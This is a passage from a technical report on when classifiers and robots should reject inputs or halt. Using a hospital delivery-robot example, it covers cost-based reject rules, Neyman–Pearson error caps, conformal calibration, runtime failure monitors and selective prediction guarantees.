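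The hospital's figures are ε1 = 1, ε2 − ε3 = 500 and π = 1/1000, so the multiplier on g is 500/999, or about 0.5. Suppose r = 0.3, which is the expected cost when the robot is 97% sure of its label. An input with g = 1 has a total of 0.80, so the robot accepts it. With g = 1.5, the total is 1.05, so the robot halts. If the robot were certain of its label, so that r = 0, it would halt only if g exceeded about 2, which is the critical likelihood ratio from the previous section.

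If the likelihood ratio depends only on the robot's novelty score, the rule gives a different score threshold for each level of confidence.

| Highest class probability | r | Halt if g exceeds | Halt if the novelty score exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| below 0.90 | above 1 | any value | any value |

A score of 1.4 is therefore acceptable when the robot is 97% sure about an obstacle, but not when it is 92% sure. Two separate alarms, one for low confidence and one for high novelty, would not go off in either case.

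*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule that compares the highest class probability with the ratio of familiar to novel density. The rule's constants reflect the penalty for accepting a novel input, the share of inputs in use that are familiar, and the limit on rejections. Chow's rule and rejecting by density alone are both special cases.

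### Limits in place of costs

The costs are hard to set, so Franc and colleagues also pose two problems that need only the ordinary loss for wrong labels. Both minimise the selective risk, which here is the average loss on the familiar inputs that the system accepts.

In the bounded TPR–FPR model, the designer sets the minimum share of familiar inputs that the system must accept and the maximum share of novel inputs that it may accept. In this report's terms, these limit the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, respectively. The designer doesn't need to know the base rate.

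The bounded precision–recall model keeps the first limit but replaces the second with a minimum share of accepted inputs that must be familiar. This does require the base rate, and when novel inputs are rare, the minimum has to be very high to have any effect. If the delivery robot accepted everything, 99.9% of its inputs would be familiar, so a hospital's requirement of 99% would not constrain it. At the robot's threshold of 1.73, where it misses 10% of novel states, the share is 99.989%.

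Franc and colleagues prove that these two problems and the cost-based one have optimal solutions of the same form. The system gives each input the label with the lowest expected loss, and rejects the input when

r(x) + μ·g(x) > λ.

In the cost-based model, μ = (ε2 − ε3)·π/(1 − π) and λ = ε1. In the other two models, the limits determine both constants. The system in those models may also have to choose at random when the two sides are exactly equal, though this hardly matters for continuous inputs. *SCOD* (2024) uses a different objective, a weighted average of the selective risk and the share of novel inputs accepted.

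The theorem lets a designer train the classifier in the ordinary way and decide afterwards what to reject. It also shows why a single score is not enough, since the likelihood ratio best separates novel from familiar inputs, while the expected loss best identifies likely mistakes on familiar inputs. Most published detectors supply only one score, so the designer cannot adjust the balance between the two tasks.

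Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data with known distributions. Three familiar classes have bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, each with a variance of 1. A quarter of all inputs are novel, and these cluster tightly around 3. All the methods use the same optimal classifier and differ only in what they reject. Both pairs of limits require a method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs. The first also requires it to accept at most 20% of novel inputs, while the second requires at least 90% of the inputs it accepts to be familiar.

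| Score used for rejecting | Selective risk, first limits | Selective risk, second limits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.88 |
| r + 0.2g | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| r alone | cannot meet them | cannot meet them | 0.76 |
| r + μg, with μ free to vary | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.88 |

Using r alone fails because the novel inputs lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's confidence is about 91%. Using g alone gives the highest selective risk of the methods that meet the limits, but it ties for the best AUROC, so a designer who chose a detector by AUROC could easily pick it. The double-score method does a little better under the second limits because, with a quarter of inputs novel, those limits allow it to accept 23% of the novel inputs instead of 20%.

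The double-score method was bound to do at least as well as the others here, since each of them is a special case of it. The tests on images are stronger evidence, but the gains are small. In one test, the familiar inputs were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the novel ones came from a related collection, CIFAR-100. Combining the highest class probability with the distance to similar training images gave an error rate of 0.652% on accepted familiar images, compared with 0.665% for the distance alone and 0.676% for the class probability alone. The combination's advantage over the distance alone is about one accepted image in 8,000. Another combination did no better than the class probability alone. The measure also uses the weight and threshold that work best on the same examples it scores, so a combination cannot do worse than its components.

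The form of the rule is better justified than any particular implementation of it. A detector's novelty score can replace the unknown g, but the designer then also has to choose μ using examples of novelty that may not resemble the next novel input.

### When the class probabilities are wrong

Even on familiar inputs, a classifier can only estimate the class probabilities. Suppose the robot is overconfident about trolleys and underconfident about people: it is right 85% of the time when it gives "trolley" 0.92, and 93% of the time when it gives "person" 0.88. With Chow's threshold of 0.9, it accepts the trolley label and rejects the person label, when it should do the opposite. No single threshold can fix this, because any threshold that rejects 0.92 also rejects 0.88.

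*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the most probable class is i, the system rejects the input when the estimated probability of i is below T_i. The robot could use thresholds of 0.95 for trolleys and 0.85 for people, which would correct both decisions.

Fumera and colleagues' method for finding the thresholds starts with values low enough that the system rejects nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when no change improves accuracy without exceeding the maximum reject rate. They admit that this may not find the best combination.

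Fumera and colleagues cite a proof that, for any reject rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. The class thresholds could all be equal, so the proof doesn't show how much they improve accuracy in practice. In a test on optical and radar images, Fumera and colleagues classified 10,944 pixels of farmland near Feltwell in England as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They used two classifiers, one that compared each pixel with its 21 nearest training examples and a small neural network. With the first, class thresholds were more accurate than a single threshold at every reject rate they tried up to 20%, and they drew similar conclusions from the neural network. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, and five adjustable thresholds can fit any given set of pixels better than one. The experiment therefore shows that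 better thresholds existed for those pixels, but not that a designer could have found them beforehand.

For two classes, Tortorella sets the reject thresholds from the measured ROC curve instead of class probabilities. The system rejects scores between a lower and an upper threshold, and the costs determine a slope on the curve's convex hull for each threshold. For some costs, the lower threshold ends up above the upper one, and rejecting is not worthwhile. This happened for four of the seven sets of costs in a test on diabetes diagnosis. For the set with the highest error costs, rejecting raised the average utility from −40.0 to −26.1, but the system declined to diagnose 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

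Neither method would stop the robot at the hose. If the classifier labels the hose a trolley with probability 0.99, a class threshold high enough to reject it would also reject almost every real trolley.

### Rejecting when the training data are too thin

An agent's confidence can be low for two reasons. An obstacle may be hard to identify however much the agent has learned, for example because it is half hidden in the dark. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the agent may have seen too few similar examples, which is epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with more data. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose rejecting only because of epistemic uncertainty.

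Regret is the extra loss that the learned predictor incurs compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution of the data. Its expected value, given an input x and the training data D, is E(x, D), and the system rejects the input when this exceeds a set threshold δ. The learned predictor's total expected loss is E(x, D) plus the expected loss that even the ideal predictor would incur.

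When every error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, the regret is the average of each model's highest class probability, minus the highest class probability after the models' predictions are averaged. Both averages include all the models that remain plausible after training and weight each model by its plausibility.

Suppose two models are equally plausible. One gives "trolley" 0.98 and "person" 0.02, and the other gives the reverse. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, so the total expected loss is 0.5. Each model's highest probability is 0.98, so the regret is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48. If both models instead give 0.5 to each class, the total expected loss is still 0.5, but the regret is zero because the ideal predictor's expected loss is also 0.5. Chow's rule treats the two cases alike, while the regret rule halts only in the first.

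Whether that is sensible depends on the fallback. In the regret formula, a rejection incurs the ideal predictor's loss plus δ, as if the system had handed the case to that predictor. A porter who walks over to a half-hidden obstacle can see it better than any predictor limited to the camera image, so halting the robot may well be worthwhile in the second case too. If the fallback has only the same image, there is no point in deferring to it.

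Franc and Paplham tested the idea on simulated data. In each of 3,000 trials they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy training points from it and compared rejecting on regret, on total uncertainty and on estimated noise alone. Rejecting on regret gave the lowest average regret over the range of reject rates, for every size of training set. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few training points, because most of it came from lack of data, but performed like noise alone with many. However, they gave the predictor the right family of curves and the true noise level, and scored all three methods on regret, which the first is designed to minimise. They leave real tasks, where they would have to approximate the regret, to future work.

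Regret can flag some novel inputs, since plausible models often disagree far from the training data. But if every plausible model labels the hose a trolley with a probability of 0.99, the regret is zero and the robot carries on. Even when the models disagree, the regret includes only the cost of a wrong label, at most 10 units for the robot, not the 500 units that the hospital loses when the robot continues in a novel state.

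## The Neyman–Pearson criterion: capping an error rate instead of pricing it

The hospital's figure of 500 needless halts per miss is a judgement, and some designers can't make one or get others to agree on it. They can instead cap the rate of one type of error and make the other as rare as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced in 1933 for testing hypotheses. The hospital might, for example, let the robot halt needlessly in at most 1% of familiar states and minimise misses within that limit.

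### The lemma

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant λ, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals the cap α. No other rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less detects more novel states. This rule differs from the one that minimises expected cost only in how the constant is chosen.

Each score that triggers an alarm raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to how common that score is in familiar states, and raises the detection rate in proportion to how common it is in novel states. The likelihood ratio is the detection gained per unit of false-alarm rate, so the designer should start with the scores that have the highest ratio and add more until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

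Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*, turns this into a short proof. Let R be the set of scores that trigger an alarm under the likelihood-ratio rule, and T the set for any rival rule that respects the cap. Scores in both sets contribute equally to both rules, so only the scores in one set but not the other matter. Let F and N be the probabilities of a group of scores in familiar and novel states. Because R uses the whole budget and T uses no more than that, F(R only) is at least F(T only). Every score in R has a likelihood ratio above λ, and every score outside R has a ratio of at most λ. Therefore

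N(R only) ≥ λ·F(R only) ≥ λ·F(T only) ≥ N(T only),

and R detects at least as many novel states as T.

MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) mentions that if the score can take only a few values, there may be no threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly α. Suppose the robot had only a warning light, which turned red in 0.5% of familiar states and 50% of novel ones, and amber in 5% of familiar states and 30% of novel ones. Under a 1% cap, halting only on red gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but always halting on amber as well would raise it to 5.5%. The best rule within the cap is to always halt on red and to halt on amber at random one time in ten. This detects 53% of novel states, compared with 50% for halting only on red.

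A hospital might object to a robot that chooses at random at an amber light. An agent that minimises expected cost never needs to randomise, because it gains nothing by randomising between two actions with the same expected cost. With a continuous score like the robot's, the Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't need to randomise either.

### Why the cap needs no costs or base rate

The false-alarm rate depends only on familiar states and the miss rate only on novel ones. The criterion never adds the two rates together, so it needs no weights for them. Once the designer has a novelty score, familiar data are enough to set the threshold. For the robot, capping false alarms at 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, the 99th percentile of the familiar scores. At that threshold, the robot misses 25% of novel states.

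The capped threshold also stays the same when the base rate changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a 5% cap on errors in one class, where the capped threshold is 1.65 whatever the class proportions. But when the other class becomes twice as common, the threshold that minimises total errors moves to 0.65, and the error rate in the class that needed protection rises to 25.7%.

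Harm can rise even when the error rates stay constant. If building works raise the share of novel states from 0.1% to 1%, a robot with a 1% false-alarm cap will still miss a quarter of them, but its misses per 100,000 decisions will rise from 25 to 250. With the hospital's costs, the average cost per decision rises from 0.135 to 1.26, while the best threshold for the new base rate would keep it to 0.27.

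### Reading a price off a cap

Like any other threshold, a capped one implies a price. If L is the likelihood ratio at the capped threshold, rearranging the cost-minimising rule shows that the threshold is optimal only when

c_M/c_F = (1 − π)/(π·L).

To find the cost ratio that a cap implies, the designer divides the odds that a state is familiar by L, the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For the robot's 1% cap, L is 11.9, so one miss counts as much as 84 needless halts, as already found for the 99th percentile. The hospital counts one miss as 500 needless halts. At that ratio, the cap's average cost is 0.135 per decision, about 45% above the lowest possible, 0.093.

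| Cap | Score threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Implied cost of a miss, in needless halts | Average cost at the hospital's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 8 | 0.269 |
| False alarms at most 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 84 | 0.135 |
| False alarms at most 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 8.8% | about 650 | 0.094 |
| Misses at most 5% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 5% | about 1,540 | 0.113 |
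| Misses at most 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 1% | about 11,900 | 0.255 |

If the likelihood ratio is hard to calculate, the designer can loosen the cap slightly and count how each type of error changes. Over 100,000 decisions, raising the robot's false-alarm cap from 1% to 1.1% adds about 100 needless halts and prevents about 1.1 misses, or roughly 88 halts per miss. This is a little above 84 because each further miss takes more halts to prevent. This method requires some examples of novel states, as does any estimate of the price.

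Even without a base rate, the cap implies that the prior odds of novelty times the cost ratio equals 1/L, which is 0.084 for the 1% cap. If the robot never halted, the harm from its misses would have to equal that of 0.084 needless halts for each familiar state it met. By the hospital's own figures, it equals that of 0.5 needless halts.

Caps on error rates can also be translated into costs. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) meets caps on several classes by training with suitable costs. With limited data, though, it is hard to know which costs will keep an error rate under a given cap. Li, Tong and Li (2020) describe this as an open question in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*.

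### When a cap is the better choice

The usual argument for caps comes from medicine. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, points out that a wrong diagnosis can cause anxiety and pain, which are hard to express as costs. Clinicians therefore often require a test to detect a set share of patients with a disease, such as 95%, and then look for the test that wrongly flags the fewest healthy people. Nowak argues that designers often don't know the prior probabilities precisely, and that a maximum error rate can be more natural to specify than a cost. A law or contract could also impose a limit that the designer would have to meet whatever the costs.

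Choosing a cap means comparing the two harms, which weakens the argument for using a cap because they can't be compared. If the hospital chooses a 1% false-alarm cap over a 5% one, it avoids about 4,000 needless halts per 100,000 decisions and accepts about 16 more misses. It has implicitly decided that preventing one miss is not worth about 245 needless halts. A cap is still practical, because people who disagree about how bad each error is may still agree on a limit, and an inspector can check it by counting needless halts.

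Caps are often arbitrary, too. The 5% level is a convention from hypothesis testing, and it is also the default in the algorithm for setting caps in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016). A fixed cap can also imply a very different cost of a miss when the detector changes. If engineers improve the robot's detector so that the means of the two bell curves are five standard deviations apart instead of three, the threshold under the 1% cap stays at 2.33, but the implied cost of a miss rises from 84 halts to about 2,400. The criterion allows false alarms right up to the cap, even when the last few alarms prevent almost no misses.

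For users with no cap in mind, Tong and colleagues suggest plotting the other error rate against each possible cap. They try this on data for predicting state-led mass killings, which began after only 60 of 6,365 observations. They conclude that a 20% cap on missed killings might be reasonable if political scientists want false alarms in no more than 40% of the other cases. This is a sensible way to choose, but it weighs one error against the other, which the cap was supposed to avoid. Where no outside limit exists, a designer who sets a cap should work out how many errors of one kind it implies accepting to prevent one of the other, and ask whether anyone would defend that ratio.

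### Choosing which error to cap

The lemma also holds with the two errors exchanged. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) recommends limiting the more severe error, and describes a version that caps misses and minimises false alarms. For an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, a miss is usually more severe. But when novel states are rare, a strict cap on misses causes many needless halts. If the robot could miss only 1% of novel states, it would have to halt in a quarter of familiar ones.

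Capping misses also requires a representative sample of novel states. Designers can collect thousands of familiar states by running the robot on an ordinary day, but they can't sample kinds of novelty they haven't thought of. This is a good reason for most of the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* to set their thresholds from clean runs. Those thresholds control false alarms, which are easier to measure than misses but may matter less.

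Researchers show the same preference for familiar data when they report a detector's performance, often using the threshold at which it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This convention is useful for comparing detectors, but at that threshold the robot would halt needlessly about 50 times in every 1,000 decisions, while encountering a novel state only once on average.

With the hospital's costs, this is almost optimal, at 0.094 per decision, but only by coincidence. If novel states were ten times rarer, a 5% false-alarm rate would cost 0.054 per decision, slightly more than the 0.050 for never halting.

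### From decisions to whole tasks

A false-alarm rate per decision can look small and still disrupt most tasks. If a task consists of T decisions in familiar states and the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^T.

Suppose a delivery takes 100 decisions. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the robot would halt needlessly during 63% of deliveries, and with a 5% rate during 99.4%. To limit needless halts to 5% of deliveries, the hospital would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per decision. The threshold would then be 3.28, and the robot would fail to detect novelty in 61% of the decisions it made in novel states.

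Successive decisions are rarely independent, because a robot in a corridor sees nearly the same thing at each moment. Suppose the 100 decisions fall into ten equal stretches, with a constant novelty score within each. The share of deliveries with a needless halt then drops from 63% to 9.6%. The average number of flagged decisions per delivery is still one, but they now come in runs of ten. Under any form of dependence between scores, the share of interrupted tasks is at least α and at most T·α. For the robot, that range is 1% to 100%, so it is safer to count interrupted deliveries than to rely on the formula.

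Correlation also makes misses more likely to persist. Suppose an oxygen hose stays in view for five decisions and the robot has a 25% chance of missing it each time. If the five scores are independent, the robot will miss only about one hose in 1,000 on all five decisions, but if the score stays the same, it will miss a quarter of them.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) cap false alarms over a whole episode without assuming independence in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose value is at least 1 outside the safe region and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the function's starting value. When engineers learn the function from data, the second condition may fail in use.

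The monitor tests that condition by betting against it. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the function and λ is a bet chosen before the change. If the condition holds, the bets make no profit on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% cap, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

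To cap the chance of any false alarm over several episodes, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes, which raises the evidence needed for an alarm in each. They also explain that their monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not directly predict danger. A robot could therefore approach the edge of the safe region without triggering an alarm, as long as the function behaved as it should.

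### Setting a cap from a limited sample

So far, we have computed the robot's 99th percentile exactly from a bell curve. A real designer has to estimate it from a sample, and the obvious method often lets the true error rate exceed the cap. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 observations split about equally between two classes. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured error rate in the class of interest at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which measures errors on different parts of the data in turn, did no better.

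Their solution is to allow a margin for bad luck. The designer sets aside n familiar states that played no part in training the detector, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if this score lies below the true (1 − α) quantile, which means that at least k of the n scores do. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of lying below the quantile, so the probability of breaking the cap is at most

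Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores from n. The designer picks the smallest k that brings this sum below a tolerance δ.

Even the highest score is a safe threshold only if (1 − α)^n is at most δ. With α and δ both 5%, this requires at least 59 familiar states. The robot's 1% cap, with the same δ, requires at least 299. With only 299, the threshold would typically be about 2.83, and the robot would miss 43% of novel states instead of 25%. With 10,000, the method would leave 83 scores above the threshold instead of 100, and the robot would miss about 27%. More data therefore reduces the extra misses the designer has to accept to be confident of meeting the cap.

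Conformal calibration needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the calibration scores and the next familiar score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. With n calibration scores, the next familiar score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. If the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, with k equal to (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the next familiar score exceeds it with probability at most α. A 1% cap requires only 99 familiar states for calibration.

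However, that probability is an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. With 99 familiar states and the highest score as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% in 37% of samples and 2% in 14%. Huang calls the conformal guarantee "control in expectation" and the one from Tong and colleagues "control in probability". For a hospital with a single robot, control in probability is closer to what "at most 1%" suggests, but a manufacturer that calibrates many robots separately might be content with a correct average.

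Setting the threshold on the same data used to train the classifier can push the error rate above its cap even on average. In Huang's simulations, classifiers that combined several medical markers and aimed to detect 95% of the protected class detected less than that on average in new data, because they were overfitted to the training sample. Huang estimates this bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half, then corrects the threshold for it.

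Tong and colleagues also assume that the observations are independent, but a robot's observations may not be. If the hospital took all 299 familiar states from three deliveries, many would be nearly identical, and the sample would contain much less information than its size suggests.

### A warning system that caps misses

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system that caps the rate of missed errors. A person watches recorded or simulated runs of a robot and stops any that become unsafe. The system stores the last state of each stopped run as an error state. In use, it takes the distance from the current state to the nearest error state, subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, and warns when the result is below a threshold. To set the threshold, Feldman and colleagues calculate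 the same quantity for each error state, leaving that state out of the store, and apply the conformal rule.

If future errors are exchangeable with the stored ones, at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs pass without a warning, on average over possible samples. With N error states, the lowest possible cap is 1/(N + 1), or 3.8% for N = 25. A warning at the moment of failure counts as a success, so the guarantee is useful only if the person stops runs early enough for the robot to recover.

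In one simulation, a four-rotor drone flew towards a target past obstacles its controller didn't know about, and 52% of its flights ended in collision. With 25 error states and a 20% cap on misses, none of 50 test flights collided, because the warning came first. Feldman and colleagues then repeated the calibration 20 times with different caps and tested it on 500 flights. The share of flights that collided without a warning stayed within ε times the collision rate, as the theory predicts.

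They also tested a drone that steered through a gate using camera images. One author watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The system used 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones for calibration, and its average miss rate stayed below the cap with every image compression method they tried. The number of false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit, varied with the compression method.

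Feldman and colleagues choose ε by dividing the share of runs allowed to fail without a warning by the share that currently fail. For a target of 5% and a controller that a viewer judged unsafe in 52 of 100 flights, ε is 9.6%. Setting the cap still requires the base rate, because the operator cares about failures without a warning per flight and ε limits only misses per failure.

The guarantee weakens when the errors in use differ from those in the sample. If d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate, the miss rate can rise to

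ε + [N/(N + 1)]·(2d − d²).

With 25 error states and a 5% cap, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit to 23%. In a test where the drone could hit pillars on either side of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% if the sample included collisions on both sides, even when their proportions changed. If the sampled collisions all came from one side, misses increased as collisions on the other side became more common. The hospital's cap would fail in the same way if the stored errors included no hoses.

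Changing the robot's behaviour can also invalidate the calibration. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone's controller avoid the whole region that triggered warnings, 32% of flights still collided, mostly near the corners of obstacles that the region didn't cover. The collision rate was 14% when they kept the original controller and switched to a backup only after a predicted warning. One advantage of using the backup was that the drone flew as it had during calibration until the switch.

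### A monitor that caps false alarms per task

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead caps false alarms over a whole run. Its monitor is for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A small neural network takes the model's internal signals as input and gives each step a failure score. It learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, with no indication of when a failure began.

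The alarm threshold varies over the run. The monitor uses part of a set of successful runs to compute the average score at each step and its usual spread. For each of the remaining successful runs, it finds the largest amount by which the score rises above the average, in units of that spread. Conformal calibration then uses these maxima to set the threshold. Because each run contributes a single maximum, the steps within it don't have to be independent. If new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a share α of them trigger a false alarm.

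Park and colleagues averaged their main results over caps of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are loose compared with the robot's 1% per decision but apply to whole tasks. Their samples were too small for much stricter caps. For familiar tasks, the calibration set had 35 runs in simulation and 12 on a real arm. They used about 30% of these runs to estimate the average and spread, which left eight or nine on the real arm, too few for a conformal cap below 10%.

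Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 on familiar tasks in simulation and was about 0.97 on the real arm. With one of the models, the varying threshold reached 0.89 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.83 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 0.73 for a constant conformal threshold. The alarms also tended to come early enough to be useful, on average between 2% and 8% of the run's length before the start of the failure, as labeled by a separate AI model.

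Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates, so these figures don't show whether false alarms stayed under the cap. This matters most for new tasks, where the calibration runs come from other tasks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability then holds only approximately, but they found that the scores of successful runs looked similar on familiar and new tasks. Balanced accuracy on new tasks was 0.83 and 0.89 for two models in simulation, but for a third, on a different benchmark, it fell from 0.86 to 0.71. If exactly 20% of that model's successful runs triggered a false alarm, the monitor would have caught only about 63% of its failures.

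## Selective prediction: error rate against the share of cases handled

People who rely on an agent often want to know how often it is wrong in the cases it handles alone, and a cap on needless halts does not limit that. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and decline others. Researchers judge these systems by coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases.

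El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives an answer for each input x, and the selection function g gives the probability of using that answer, which is usually 0 or 1. Then

coverage = E[g(x)],

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y)·g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where y is the right answer.

In a noise-free problem, one of the rules that the learner considers labels every case correctly. The learner can avoid all mistakes by keeping every rule that fits its training examples and declining any case on which those rules disagree, because the correct rule is always among them. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, the learner may have to decline every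 case. Most real problems are noisy, so designers usually set a threshold on a confidence score instead.

### A curve from ten cases

The risk–coverage curve shows selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose the delivery robot labels ten obstacles and a porter checks the labels. The designer accepts the cases one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest.

| Confidence | Label | Coverage down to this case | Selective risk |
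|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.65 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so recalibrating them without changing their order would not change it. With a perfect order, the three errors would come last and the robot could handle seven obstacles without a mistake. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between real and perfect curves to five causes: noise that no classifier could remove, a classifier that fits the problem poorly, a poor ranking of cases, small samples, and flaws in implementation or changes in the data.

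### Fixing the risk or the coverage

A designer can use the curve to find the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within a permitted limit. If the hospital permits a selective risk of 15%, the robot should accept the first seven obstacles. The designer can also use the curve to find the lowest risk that meets a required coverage. If the robot has to handle at least 80% of obstacles, it should accept nine rather than eight, because the ninth label is right and lowers the selective risk.

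In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc and colleagues prove that the solution to both problems, as in Chow's version with costs, is to decline when even the best answer's expected loss is above a threshold. The three versions differ only in how the designer finds the threshold and what happens to cases exactly at it.

These ties don't affect the expected cost in Chow's version, but they can matter when the risk or coverage is limited, as with a capped error rate. In the discussion of Chow's rule, the robot's highest class probability for 1,000 obstacles was 0.99 in 800 cases, 0.95 in 100, 0.8 in 60 and 0.6 in 40. Suppose the hospital allows a selective risk of up to 2%. Accepting the first 900 gives 13 expected errors, a risk of 1.4%. Also accepting the next 60 gives 25 expected errors, a risk of 2.6%. The best rule accepts each of those 60 with probability 0.46, which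 brings the risk to 2% and the coverage to 92.8%.

In this example, the threshold on expected loss is 0.2, ten times the permitted risk of 0.02. The permitted risk is an average over all accepted cases, and the 800 easy obstacles keep that average low enough for the robot to accept some much riskier ones. If the designer mistakenly applied the 0.02 limit to each case separately, the robot would accept only the 800 easy obstacles.

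At the threshold set by the permitted risk, the robot has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the hospital is implicitly treating one wrong label as being as bad as five halts. If one wrong label is instead as bad as ten halts, as assumed earlier, the robot should accept only the first 900 obstacles.

The choice of loss matters even more for novel states. If only misses count, and each counts as one error, the robot could ignore every alarm and stay within a permitted risk of 1%, because only 0.1% of states are novel. If each miss instead counts as a loss of 500, the selective risk is 0.5 when the robot never halts and about 0.053 at its best threshold of 1.73.

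### A threshold with a guarantee

A curve measured on a sample may look better than the true one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose a threshold that keeps the true error rate below a target r with probability at least 1 − δ. They take a trained network and m labelled examples not used to train it, sort the examples by confidence, and run a binary search that tries log₂ m thresholds, rounded up.

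At each threshold, the algorithm counts the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, e. It then solves

Σ C(n, j)·b^j·(1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k, summed from j = 0 to e,

for b. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of δ/k. If b is below r, the search tries accepting more cases, and otherwise it tries accepting fewer. Dividing δ by k ensures that all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

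Ten cases are far too few to put a tight bound on the error rate. The robot made no errors on its three most confident labels, but even with a single threshold and δ = 5%, the upper bound on its true error rate would be 63%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.1% on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. In "top-5" scoring, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

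| Test | Permitted error rate | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

The CIFAR-10 network mislabeled about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all, so declining a fifth of the images removed most of the errors. On the harder datasets, the same kind of guarantee required the network to decline most images unless it was allowed five guesses per image.

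A system can meet its target even when the designer has too little data to show it. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many accepted, labelled cases a designer needs for an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% of answers are right. If the true error rate is 5%, the designer needs 179 cases for a single guarantee, or 450 per group to certify fifty groups at once. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Priye and colleagues also tested a language model that either made a software tool call or deferred to a person. Their certified rule let calls through freely with a target of 70% but blocked nearly all of them at 90%.

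### Training a separate rejector

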